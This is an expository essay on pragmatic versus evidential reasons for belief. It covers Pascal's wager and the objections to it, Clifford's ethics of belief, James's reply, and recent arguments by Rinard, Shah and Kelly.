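# Pragmatic and Evidential Reasons for Belief, from Pascal, Clifford and James to Today

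## Two kinds of reason for believing, and Pascal's wager

A reason for belief is a consideration that counts in favour of believing something. Usually it is evidence, such as footprints in the snow, which count in favour of believing that someone has walked past. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else can count, in particular the good or bad consequences of holding the belief. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates urges his companion to believe in the value of inquiry because this belief makes people better, braver and more active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* lists this as the first recorded argument that appeals to such consequences. The most famous is by the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. W. K. Clifford and William James took opposite sides in the nineteenth century, and the current phase of the debate began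 around 1990.

### Evidence and benefit

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin twenty times behind a screen. The chance that every toss landed heads is about one in a million. A rich eccentric offers Anna a million pounds if, at noon tomorrow, she believes that all twenty landed heads, and the eccentric has a reliable way to check. Everything Anna knows about coins counts against this belief, and the money has no bearing on whether it is true, since the tosses are already over. Yet having the belief would plainly be good for her.

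What Anna knows about coins is an *evidential reason*, a consideration that bears on whether a proposition is true. The money is a *pragmatic reason*, one that bears on whether believing the proposition would be good for oneself or others. Moral considerations count as pragmatic. Reisner, in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016), reports Gilbert Harman's test for evidential reasons, by which a fact is an evidential reason to believe something if that thing is more probable given the fact than without it. The eccentric's offer fails the test. *Evidentialism* is the view that only evidential reasons are reasons for belief. *Pragmatism*, in this debate, is the view that there are also pragmatic reasons for belief, and is distinct from the American theory of truth of the same name.

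The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) gives a more ordinary example. A parent comes home to a suspicious smell, and her teenage son tells her it is only incense. She knows that their relationship will suffer badly if she comes to see him as a habitual drug user. The smell is some evidence that he is lying, but the threat to their relationship gives her a pragmatic reason to believe him.

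People often confuse two inferences that start from value. The first is that *p* is true because it would be good if *p* were true. This is a fallacy, the *argumentum ad consequentiam*. In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) attribute the fault to a mismatch between a premise about what is desirable and a conclusion about what is the case. One of their examples is the claim that research into racial differences in intelligence cannot be right because its results will lead to discrimination. The harm might be a reason not to carry out the research, but it cannot make the findings false.

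The other inference moves from "it would be good to believe *p*" to "believe *p*." Its conclusion is a recommendation, as in the ordinary practical argument that one should do something because it will turn out well, so the mismatch disappears. The dispute is over whether this inference is a good one.

The confusion is understandable, because "you should believe it" normally amounts to "it is true". The website The Fallacy Files charges the creationist Henry Morris with the fallacy for citing the "salutary influence" of belief in special creation. A reader objected that Morris had argued only for accepting creationism, not for its truth. The editor replied that arguing for one is generally arguing for the other, and that Morris had listed the point beside claims about the age of the earth. The editor is probably right about Morris, but the equivalence does not always hold. Pascal is the clearest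 exception, since he argues for belief while admitting that he has no proof.

Believing *p* also differs from acting on the possibility of *p*, and from taking steps that will cause one to believe *p*. If a bookmaker offers Anna two million pounds for a one-pound stake on twenty heads, she can take the bet without believing anything odd about the coin, because the odds offered are long enough to justify the stake. She could also visit a hypnotist who will implant the belief before noon, and the money would be an ordinary reason for that action. Evidentialists don't object to the bet and need not object to the visit to the hypnotist, but they deny that the money is a reason for the belief itself.

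### The wager step by step

Pascal never finished *Pensées*, the book in which the wager appears. The argument survives on two pieces of paper, which the philosopher Ian Hacking describes as full of erasures and afterthoughts, with handwriting running in every direction. Pascal begins by setting aside the evidence on whether God exists. "Reason can decide nothing here," he writes, because God, if there is one, is beyond human comprehension.

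An imagined opponent replies that in that case the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal answers, "you must wager. It is not optional." Anyone can *suspend judgement*, which is to consider a question and neither believe nor disbelieve the answer proposed. But a person who does so until death forgoes whatever the believer stands to gain, just as the atheist does, so there are only two options as far as gain and loss go.

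Pascal first writes that if you bet on God and win, you win everything, and if you lose, you lose nothing. His opponent rightly objects that you may be staking too much, since a religious life requires sacrifices that bring no reward if there is no God. Pascal replies by considering the odds. If the chances are even and you stake one life, a prize of two lives makes the bet fair. A prize of three makes it favourable, because an even chance of three lives is worth one and a half, more than the one you staked. But the prize here is an eternity of happy life, which is so large that the exact odds no longer matter.

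The modern way to put this uses *expected value*, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the reader gives to God's existence, and let f1, f2 and f3 be any finite numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the choice like this:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
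|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The two expected values are then

E(wager for God) = ∞·*p* + f1(1 − *p*) = ∞

E(wager against God) = f2·*p* + f3(1 − *p*), which is finite.

The argument's two remaining premises are that a rational person gives God's existence some probability above zero and that a rational person chooses the option with the greatest expected value. It follows that a rational person wagers for God.

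The conclusion is about what to do and leaves open whether God exists. The argument does not change *p*, so a reader who started out thinking there was a one-in-a-hundred chance that God exists has no new reason to think it more likely. Pascal therefore does not commit the fallacy, because he never treats the goodness of salvation as evidence that salvation is available. But Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, questions whether a person's values alone can ever be an adequate reason for that person to revise how confident they are, and more arithmetic will not settle that question.

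The wager also differs from Anna's case because Pascal's reader gets the infinite prize only if the belief is true, whereas Anna gets her million whether or not the coin landed heads. Near the end, Pascal does add a benefit that doesn't depend on the belief being true, when he promises that the believer will become honest, humble and generous and so gain in this life as well.

The infinite prize made Pascal's wager famous, but the argument from the value of believing does not depend on it. Suppose the probability that God exists is 0.01, the religious life involves a loss of 1 whether or not God exists, and the prize is worth 1,000. The expected value of wagering is then 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = 9, against 0 for declining. With this prize, wagering is better than declining only if the probability is above one in a thousand. A reader who puts it at one in ten thousand would need a prize worth more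 than 10,000.

An infinite prize lets Pascal avoid this problem, but Hájek (2003) points out in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that a finite prize can do nearly as well. Only finitely many people, past and future, give God's existence a positive (and not infinitely small) probability, so one of these probabilities is the smallest. A prize big enough to persuade that most sceptical person is big enough to persuade the rest.

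### Objections to the calculation

Pascal's table allows only two possibilities, that God exists or that he does not, and critics have long objected that there are others. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way, and J. L. Mackie later added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Odin. If several gods each offer an infinite reward to their own followers, and each has some positive probability, then several incompatible wagers have infinite expected value, and comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer one of them. There might even be a god who punishes those who wager and rewards those who do not, a "perverse master" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits to Michael Martin. In the finite version, if such a god has the same probability of 0.01 and offers the same prize of 1,000, declining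 to wager has an expected value of 10, against 9 for wagering.

Defenders mostly reply that the gods are not equally probable. George Schlesinger proposes that when several options have infinite expected value, one should choose between them by probability. Jeff Jordan would dismiss the invented gods because no tradition backs them, and William Lycan and Schlesinger together argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis. These replies have some force, but they appeal to evidence, or to something very like it, and Pascal began by denying that reason could decide anything here. James Franklin argues instead that Pascal was writing for men of the world in the Paris of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka doubts this, since such people knew of Judaism, Islam and several sorts of Protestantism. If Franklin is right, the wager has a much smaller audience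 than it seemed to have, which is close to William James's complaint that it moves only those already inclined to believe.

Paul Bartha's more ingenious answer lets the probabilities change. In each round, a god's probability rises or falls according to how well a wager on that god does compared with the average, and a set of probabilities is acceptable only if it is stable under this process. Oppy works through an example with a jealous god, who rewards only followers, and a very nice god, who rewards everyone. If each starts with a probability of 1/2, the jealous god's probability rises to 2/3, then 6/7, and on towards 1. But the process raises a god's probability *because* wagering on that god is advantageous. Evidentialists reject this step, and Bartha lists it among the assumptions one must grant first. The result also depends on which gods are included. With one nice god, one perverse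 god and the option of wagering on neither, the process settles on neither.

Another objection grants all of Pascal's premises but denies that his conclusion follows. Someone could toss a coin instead of wagering outright, then wager for God on heads and against on tails. Half of infinity is infinity, so the toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. Antony Duff raised this objection in 1986, and Hájek extends it to rolling a die, buying a lottery ticket and finally to any action. Someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer still has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is also infinite. If so, every action has the same expected value, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

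Monton, in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again, and will sooner or later get heads. The reply works for coins but not for every randomizing device. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, and wagers only if a particular face comes up. The chances shrink so fast that, as Robertson showed, the probability of ever wagering is only one half.

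A larger chance of an infinite good seems worth more than a smaller one. Jackson and Rogers argue that anyone offered a 0.9 chance or a 0.1 chance of an infinite good should obviously take the 0.9. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, captures this by measuring each outcome relative to the best one, so that salvation counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Wagering outright is then worth *p*, and the coin toss is worth *p*/2.

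Hájek thinks that repairs of this general kind conflict with Pascal's theology. If halving the chance of salvation halves its value, then salvation behaves like a quantity that could be larger, which contradicts Pascal's claim that it is the best thing possible. Jackson and Rogers would give up that claim. Doing so matters little to anyone more interested in reasons for belief than in Pascal's view of heaven. The finite version needs no such repair, because the coin toss is worth 4.5 and the outright wager 9.

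Others doubt that an infinite value makes sense. Standard decision theory includes a continuity axiom, which Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate with a dial that controls the chance of salvation. Suppose you prefer salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. As the dial turns down, the gamble between salvation and nothing should at some point be worth exactly a dollar to you. If salvation is infinitely good, there is no such point, because any chance of it above zero is worth more than the dollar. The usual reply is to treat salvation's value as enormous but finite.

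Enormous finite prizes also cause trouble. In a story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. The expected value is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. Many people conclude that very small probabilities should count as zero, but Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount them will accept series of bets on which they are certain to lose money. Hájek and Jackson leave open whether to discount small probabilities. They also note that discounting would not release everyone from the wager. A probability of 0.01 that God exists, for example, is far larger than one in 10 quadrillion.

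Pascal's argument fails for a reader who assigns God's existence a probability of exactly zero, since zero times infinity counts as zero in this arithmetic. It also fails for a reader who assigns no probability at all, and Pascal's remark that reason can decide nothing lends some support to that response.

### Belief that cannot be chosen at will

Even if the calculation holds, accepting it may not produce belief. Pascal's imagined reader accepts it but protests that he is "forced to wager" and yet made in such a way that "I cannot believe". Anna may likewise want the million pounds very much and find that wanting it does nothing to convince her about the coin.

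Some evidentialists used to rest their case on the fact that belief is involuntary. They argued that nobody can have a reason to do what they cannot do, and that people can believe only in response to what they take to be evidence, so the benefits of a belief are not reasons to hold it. Reisner replies that no reading of "can" makes this argument work. If it means "can at will", there are no reasons for belief of any kind, because people do not believe at will on the evidence either. If it means what a person is psychologically able to believe at a given moment, then people can believe only what they already do, and someone who never responds to evidence has no reason to respond to it.

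Pascal answers this difficulty by recommending actions that people can choose even when they cannot choose to believe. He tells the reader that his passions, rather than a lack of proofs, are the obstacle, and that he should copy people who were once in the same state. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said, and belief followed. Hájek accordingly takes "wagering for God" to mean an ongoing way of life, kept up until death, that fosters belief. On that reading, the wager is strictly an argument for taking steps that will cause one to believe.

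The steps may fail to produce belief. Oppy doubts that on Pascal's theology anything less than belief would earn the prize, though a follower of Pascal could answer that God would reward a sincere attempt. If only belief will do, the calculation must include the chance of success. If the religious life brings belief half the time, the finite wager is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 4, which is still favourable. If it brings belief less than one time in ten, the expected value is negative and the religious life is not worth starting.

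Pascal acknowledges a further drawback. The practice "will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness"; the French for the last part is *vous abêtira*, literally "will make you a beast". His imagined reader replies that this is just what he is afraid of. Pascal asks what he has to lose, but does not deny that the practice works partly by dulling the judgement that had prevented belief.

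## Clifford's rule against careless belief and James's exception

Pascal's reader fears that learning to believe will dull his judgement. Two centuries later, the English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that such damage is a reason never to believe without sufficient evidence, however pleasant or useful the belief. He first presented the argument in April 1876 to the Metaphysical Society, where clergymen, scientists and politicians debated religion, and published it the next year. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, the journal's editor seems to have lost his job for publishing it.

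### The shipowner

Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), imagines a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. People have hinted that she is not seaworthy, and he thinks perhaps he ought to have her overhauled, at great expense. Instead he talks himself out of his doubts by reflecting that she has come through many storms and that Providence will surely protect these families. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

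Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. His sincerity is no excuse, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him." Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He thinks the owner is just as guilty in this version, because he had already done wrong when the ship left port, and good luck afterwards cannot undo that. Clifford judges the owner by how he came to his belief, and its turning out true has no bearing on that.

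Clifford's shipowner has two faults that are easy to confuse. He believes on too little evidence, and he stifles his doubts when he could have looked into them. Peter van Inwagen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, draws a separate principle from the second fault, that it is wrong to ignore relevant evidence or dismiss it too easily. Many readers who condemn the shipowner probably do so at least as much for stifling his doubts as for what he came to believe.

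### From one ship to every belief

One could object that the owner's fault lay in sending the ship out, since he could have believed her sound and still had her inspected. Clifford grants that someone who cannot shake off a belief still has a choice about what to do. But he thinks judging the action is not enough, because a person who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as someone who is really in doubt.

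Clifford adds that even a belief that leads to no action today makes it easier to accept others like it, and may lead to action years later. He also holds that no belief is private, because people pass their ideas on. A labourer talking in the village alehouse, for example, may help to keep a superstition alive.

Clifford also argues that careless belief damages character. A thief may do little harm by taking money that nobody misses, but he makes himself dishonest, and a society of thieves would cease to be a society. Similarly, a careless belief may be true, or may never matter, but whoever adopts it becomes more credulous. His friends grow careless too, and learn to tell him what he would like to hear. Clifford says that a society that loses the habit of testing things will sink back into savagery. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon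 insufficient evidence."

This is an evidential rule, but Clifford defends it partly by pointing to the harm done by breaking it, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument as a moral pragmatic one. His position is consistent, because a rule can forbid people to weigh the benefits case by case and still be justified by the benefits of following it, as a ban on judges accepting gifts is.

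A rule defended in this way is open to cases in which keeping it does more harm than breaking it. In the encyclopedia's example, extraterrestrials will destroy humankind unless Clifford acquires a belief for which he lacks sufficient evidence, and they supply pills that produce it. He would obviously do no wrong by swallowing them. A defender might answer that the rule is about beliefs, while swallowing a pill is an action. But Clifford was worried about the harm that comes from having a belief, and here the harm would come from not having it. Clifford does insist that a bad action stays bad whatever its results, but the argument from credulity cannot establish that, because it is about results.

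The step from important beliefs to all beliefs is weaker still. Clifford says the shipowner's belief was of great importance to other people. He extends his verdict to every belief on the ground that every belief has some effect, but a belief can have some effect without mattering enough to justify that verdict. In 1878 the Catholic editor William George Ward gave the example of a villager who believes, without any evidence, that his village's cricket team is better than the next village's. That belief seems unlikely to make society sink back into savagery, the danger Clifford warned of. More moderate evidentialists hold a military pilot choosing a target to a very high standard, but require much less of someone who believes there is milk in the fridge.

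Clifford's best answer is that habits spread, so a man who believes whatever he likes about cricket will do the same about ships. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse defend him by comparing the careless believer to a dieter who says "just this once". Magnus (2020) replies in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism* that he has sometimes made himself ill by eating a whole packet of sweets, but that this is no reason to give up sweets for ever. How far carelessness spreads from small matters to large ones is a psychological question, and Clifford offers little evidence about it.

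Refusing to believe can also do harm. Ichikawa (2024), in *The Ethics of Belief (From a Philosophical Perspective)*, describes a man who asks a stranger whether an office will still be open at 4:30. The stranger knows and tells him, but the man distrusts the answer because of the stranger's working-class accent. He has not broken Clifford's rule, because suspending judgement never breaks it. But he has treated the stranger unfairly, and anyone who defends the rule by pointing to the harm of credulity should count this harm too. Ichikawa also notes that the word "insufficient" makes the rule hard to deny, just as it is hard to deny that nobody should take a holiday with insufficient funds. People can still dispute how much evidence is enough, and whether anything besides evidence counts.

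Clifford's standard is milder than his slogan. He lets people believe the word of an honest and well-informed witness, and infer what they have not observed from what they have. He also thinks people often have a duty "to act upon probabilities" before they have enough evidence to believe, because they may get that evidence only by acting and watching what happens. So a one-in-twenty chance that the ship will sink with everyone aboard is reason enough for the shipowner to pay for an overhaul, even if he does not believe she is unsound.

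### James's genuine options

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture to the philosophy clubs of Yale and Brown. He calls anything proposed for belief a hypothesis, and a choice between two hypotheses an option. His exception to Clifford's rule covers only a *genuine option*, meaning one that is living, forced and momentous.

An option is living if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. James expected his audience to feel some pull from both Christianity and agnosticism, but none from theosophy or Islam. An option is forced if there is no way to avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella or without one is not forced, since one can stay at home, but the choice to "accept this truth or go without it" is. An option is momentous if the stakes are high and the chance may not come again, like an invitation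 to join Nansen's expedition to the North Pole.

The option also has to be one that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds." When these conditions hold, James says, our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and other leanings, not only may but must decide. He says "must" because he thinks suspending judgement is also a decision, made out of fear of being wrong, and carries the same risk of missing the truth as disbelief. He does not mean that anyone is obliged to believe.

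James puts most of science outside the exception because facts about physical nature do not depend on us, there is seldom any hurry, and having a theory of X-rays makes no difference to most people. In such cases he advises suspending judgement and continuing to weigh the reasons on each side. A chemist may find a hypothesis promising enough to spend a year testing it, but if the tests are inconclusive he has lost only the year. But James thinks science needs investigators who badly want their own ideas confirmed, provided they are equally nervous of deceiving themselves.

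James's exception would not help Anna either. Her knowledge of coins is enough to decide whether all twenty tosses landed heads, so on James's view she may not let the million pounds decide what she believes.

### "Believe truth! Shun error!"

James's exception rests on his observation that we have two different commandments, to believe truth and to shun error. Horowitz points out in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* that believing everything would achieve the first goal and believing nothing would achieve the second. Everyone has to strike some balance. James thinks Clifford fears error too much, and compares him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

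James gives no formula, but modern philosophers have reconstructed the idea as one. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, and Pettigrew (2015), in *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, both work along these lines. Let a true belief be worth *a*, let a false one cost *b*, and let suspending judgement be worth 0. If *p* is the probability of the proposition on the evidence, then

expected value of believing = *p*·*a* − (1 − *p*)·*b*,

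which is greater than 0 when *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Someone who minds error as much as she values truth has *a* = *b*, and should believe whatever is more than 50% likely. Someone who minds error nine times as much as she values truth has *b* = 9*a*, and should believe only what is more than 90% likely. If a proposition is 80% likely, the first believes it, for an expected gain of 0.6*a*. The second suspends judgement, because believing it would have an expected value of −*a*.

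The values *a* and *b* concern only truth and error, not comfort or reward. Anna's million would need a separate term, added to the value of believing both when the belief is true and when it is false. An evidentialist can therefore accept the formula, since the evidence fixes *p* and the believer's attitude to error fixes only how high *p* has to be.

The formula also falls short of what James wanted. When the evidence is evenly balanced, *p* is 1/2, and believing beats suspending judgement only if *a* is greater than *b*. But then believing the opposite also beats suspending judgement, so the formula supports believing both that a coin landed heads and that it did not. Pettigrew finds that the same weighting fails to rule out contradictory beliefs. If *b* is at least as large as *a*, the formula does not favour belief on evenly balanced evidence, which is where James most wanted to allow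 it.

Pettigrew's remedy is to stop using the probability. Each attitude gets a score of λ times its best outcome plus (1 − λ) times its worst, where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the person's boldness. Believing then beats suspending judgement when λ > *b*/(*a* + *b*). The threshold is the same as before, but the person's boldness now has to exceed it, instead of the probability. Since a hypothesis and its rival score equally well, the choice between them has to rest on something other than the score. James would be happy to leave that choice to our passional nature, but an evidentialist would not.

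How a person weighs the two commandments also seems not to affect how confident she should be. Suppose two people have the same evidence about an election. One is 70% confident that the Democrat will win, while the other, who is more afraid of error, is only 60% confident. Horowitz argues that the difference in their goals does not justify the difference in their confidence. On the standard measures of accuracy, someone whose evidence supports 70% confidence can expect to be most accurate by being exactly 70% confident, however she weighs truth against error. At most, then, this weighting determines how high confidence must be to count as belief.

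### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James also argues that holding a belief sometimes makes it more likely to be true, an argument Magnus separates from the one about risk. A few robbers can loot a whole train, James observes, because they can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers all believed that the whole carriage would rise, each of them would rise, and nobody would even attempt to rob a train. The belief is self-fulfilling for the passengers as a group, but much less so for any one passenger, who may stand up trusting the others and find himself alone.

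In an earlier essay, *The Sentiment of Rationality*, James gives an example that involves only one person. He imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and gets stuck where the only escape is a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he is confident, his feet are steady and he may get across. If he has just been reading Clifford and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

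Suppose the climber has an 80% chance of making the leap if he is confident and a 30% chance if he is not. Either confidence or doubt would then fit the evidence, because success is likely if he is confident and unlikely if he doubts. The evidence gives him no reason to choose one state over the other, but his wish to live plainly gives him a reason to be confident. An evidentialist may accept this case, because the climber never holds a belief that his evidence makes improbable once he holds it.

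Aikin and Talisse go further and say that a climber who understands his situation has sufficient evidence, since his own confidence is evidence that he will succeed. Magnus objects that this evidence does not exist until the climber has made up his mind, so he cannot use it to decide. That seems right. The evidence allows the climber to be confident, but his reason to be confident rather than doubtful is the value of surviving.

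The fit is also less exact than it looks. For someone with a threshold of 90%, a chance of 80% is too low for belief. Magnus sharpens the problem by supposing that the chance of success is always nine-tenths of the climber's confidence, to allow for a freak gust of wind. A completely certain climber then has only a 90% chance, so he is overconfident. Confidence matches the chance exactly only at zero, so a climber who insists on a perfect match must be certain that he will fall, which leaves him no chance of success. James would tell him to be certain and jump, but a strict evidentialist could not.

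### Wishful thinking, acting and hoping

John Hick complained that James had issued "an unrestricted license for wishful thinking." James had expected this kind of objection. He said that his critics were thinking of the schoolboy who defined faith as believing "something that you know ain't true", but that his exception covered only living options that the intellect cannot settle.

These conditions exclude a good deal, but the requirement that an option be living excludes less than James suggests. He admits that fear, prejudice and upbringing help decide which hypotheses feel like real possibilities, so a superstition is a living option for someone brought up in it. Most of the protection against careless belief must therefore come from the condition that the evidence leaves the question open, and people who want something to be true are poor judges of whether it does. The shipowner could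 easily have told himself that the state of his ship was an open question.

James also argues that a rule is irrational if it would keep him from acknowledging certain truths that were really there. Allen Wood answers that every rule restricting belief might do this, including James's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends James by limiting the argument to truths that depend on belief and truths whose evidence comes only to people who already believe. James suggests that religion may be of the second kind, since a personal God, like a potential friend, might have to be met halfway. He may be right, but any sect can say the same of its own doctrines, and people outside the sect can't check whether it is true.

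A different objection is that people can act on a hypothesis without believing it, as Clifford allowed. James replies in a note that belief is measured by action, so anyone who forbids us to believe in religion also forbids us to act as we would if we believed. James overstates the connection, because action depends on the stakes as well as on belief. Anna could therefore sensibly bet a pound on twenty heads at the right odds while almost sure she would lose it.

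It can be hard to tell whether a scientist believes a hypothesis or is only gambling on it. Magnus discusses Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The evidence was mixed, and infecting piglets with the bacterium had shown no effect. Marshall drank a vial of it, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. His research funding was running out, so perhaps he just had more to gain from a long shot than his colleagues did. Magnus answers that Marshall was already recommending treatments for patients, where he had no such special stake, and that his senior colleagues received these recommendations coolly. This is good evidence that he was more confident than they were, but it does not show that he had to believe the hypothesis to test it.

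John Stuart Mill, whose essay on theism was published in 1874, after his death, preferred hope to belief. He thought that people may hope for a life after death as long as it is possible for all they know and the hope does some good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the practical difficulty that people who build a religious life on hope will tend to acquire the belief, by the process that Pascal recommended. If they think they ought not to believe, they will have to guard against this effect of their own practice. Hope also will not always have the same effect as belief. If hope alone would steady the climber's feet, he has no need to believe that he will succeed, but James assumes that he must feel sure.

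James disliked Pascal's wager. He thought that faith adopted after "such a mechanical calculation" would lack faith's inner soul, and said that in God's place he would take particular pleasure in denying such believers their reward. Yet he too appeals to what a believer stands to gain, and he calls the wager "a regular clincher" for people who already lean towards belief. Pascal tells readers who cannot believe to acquire the belief, and if the prize is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify the wager. James defends people whom a belief already attracts, says that they may wait if they prefer, and promises that religion, if true, makes them better off "even now". He also defers to clear evidence, so he does not defend believing when someone has good evidence that the chance of God's existence is only one in a hundred, although on Pascal's reckoning that person still has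 a reason to wager.

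## Whether a benefit can be a reason to believe: the modern argument

James let people's hopes settle a question only when the evidence could not. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, finds this restriction arbitrary. She argues that if a benefit is ever a reason to believe something, it is still a reason when the evidence is against it, though perhaps not a decisive one. One of her examples is a patient with a potentially fatal illness, who has about a 20% chance of survival if she believes she will survive and about 5% if she does not.

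Believing that she will live raises the patient's chance of survival from about 5% to about 20%. Even if she believes it, she will probably die, so her belief is probably false. James's climber was likely to succeed once he was confident, which is why an evidentialist could accept his confidence. The evidence is against the patient's belief whether or not she holds it, so any good reason she has to hold it is pragmatic.

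An evidentialist might advise the patient to act as if she will recover, without believing it. Rinard (2018) replies in *Equal treatment for belief* that in some possible cases only real belief will help. Suppose the patient's case is one of them.

### Two tests for a reason

Some evidentialists argue that a benefit is the wrong sort of thing to be a reason for belief. Nishi Shah's argument, from 2006, runs as follows in Rinard's account:

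1. A consideration is a reason to do something, or to be in some state, only if it can move a person to it directly.
2. Only evidence can move a person directly to believe something.
3. Therefore, only evidence can be a reason to believe something.

Shah applies this to Pascal's wager. A reader whom Pascal convinces forms an intention to go to mass and mix with believers, but doesn't immediately start to believe in God. Shah concludes that the possible reward is a reason to take those steps, not a reason to believe.

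Thomas Kelly's argument, from 2002, concerns the *basis* of a belief, which is the consideration for which a person actually holds it:

1. A consideration is a reason for a belief only if it could be the basis of that belief.
2. If a consideration is the basis of a belief, the belief will ordinarily end when the person sees that the consideration no longer holds.
3. A belief does not end when the person sees that it has stopped being beneficial.
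4. Therefore, a benefit cannot be a reason for a belief.

Kelly intends the first two premises to hold for actions and other states as well. He imagines someone who follows Pascal's advice, comes to believe in God, and later decides that the wager was a bad bet. This person may try to lose his faith, perhaps by joining a community of atheists, but he will not lose it at once. Evidence seems to work differently, since someone who believes a shop is open because of a sign in the window will usually stop believing it on learning that the sign is out of date.

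Rinard replies that both tests rule out ordinary reasons. Suppose you are going snowshoeing and know that wool socks will be more comfortable than cotton ones. That is clearly a reason to wear wool. But the thought of comfort doesn't directly result in your wearing wool socks, because you first have to open the drawer and find them, so comfort fails Shah's test. Later your feet get too hot, and cotton would be more comfortable. You keep wearing wool until you can sit down, take off the snowshoes and change, so comfort fails Kelly's test too.

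An evidentialist could instead say that comfort is a reason for putting on the socks, which leads to wearing them. But comfort makes you put them on only by first making you intend to. Shah could relax his test to allow reasons that work through an intention, but then evidence would fail it, since on his own view evidence produces belief without any intention to believe.

The evidentialist might instead say that pragmatic reasons are reasons for intending. Rinard answers with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. You will receive an enormous sum if you intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a couple of hours. The money depends only on today's intention, so tomorrow there will be no point in drinking. Since you know this now, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink, however much you want the money. The benefit of having the intention does not move you directly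 to have it, so by Shah's test the benefit is not a reason to intend. Rinard concludes that the tests leave no pragmatic reasons for anything.

Her conclusion is slightly too strong. The warmth of wool does move you directly to intend to wear it, because it makes wearing wool worthwhile, whereas the reward in the toxin puzzle is for the intention alone. Shah accepts that such a reward is no reason to intend, and an evidentialist can say the same about a reward for a belief. But this evidentialist still has to deny that comfort is a reason to wear wool socks, and anyone who doesn't already accept Shah's test has little motive to deny it. Rinard claims only a stalemate, doubting that either side has an argument that should convince the other.

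In 2018 Rinard also attacked Kelly's second premise, arguing that a benefit can be the basis of a belief even when it works indirectly. A driver who sees a police car slows down by pressing the brake, but her reason for slowing down is to avoid a ticket. Similarly, a person offered a billion dollars to hold some belief might take a pill that makes the evidence seem to favour it. Rinard thinks that the apparent evidence is then only the means of believing, and the money is the basis. Kelly could answer that, once the pill has worked, this person would keep the belief if the offer lapsed but drop it if the evidence no longer seemed to favour it. But the driver might also take a moment to speed up after the police car had gone, so a delay in dropping the belief would not by itself show that the money wasn't its basis.

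### Equal Treatment

In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) asks you to imagine a birthday present containing a book about happiness and a machine with three buttons. According to the book, happy people tend to spend time in nature, listen to music and believe in an afterlife. One button takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, another plays a favourite CD, and the third makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. You want to enjoy a week's holiday, so you press all three.

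Most people would call it rational to be in the rainforest and to listen to the music, but irrational to believe in the afterlife. Rinard sees no good reason for the difference. Her principle of *Equal Treatment* is that the rationality of a belief depends on the same things, in the same way, as the rationality of any other state. The principle does not settle what those things are. But if being in the rainforest is rational because it has the highest expected value, any belief with the highest expected value is rational too. Anna could have a hypnotist implant the belief that the coin landed heads twenty times. If the million pounds outweighs whatever harm the belief does, on this view both her visit to the hypnotist and the belief itself are rational.

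Equal Treatment has two main rivals. Evidentialists hold that a belief is rational when the evidence supports it. Rinard objects that they need one theory for belief and another for everything else. Other philosophers hold that "rational" has two senses, so that Anna's belief is rational in a practical sense but irrational in an epistemic one, which concerns truth or knowledge. Rinard replies that rationality should guide people, and nobody can follow two conflicting instructions. People do live with conflicting standards, and can find a remark both funny and unkind, but they still need a single answer when deciding whether to make it.

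Any pragmatist has to explain why following the evidence seems so central to being rational. Rinard answers that true beliefs are usually useful. A person buying a house is better off knowing what a crack in the basement means, and evidence is the best guide to that. She compares always following the evidence to always singing on key, which is nearly always best, but not when a tyrant will torture the singer for it.

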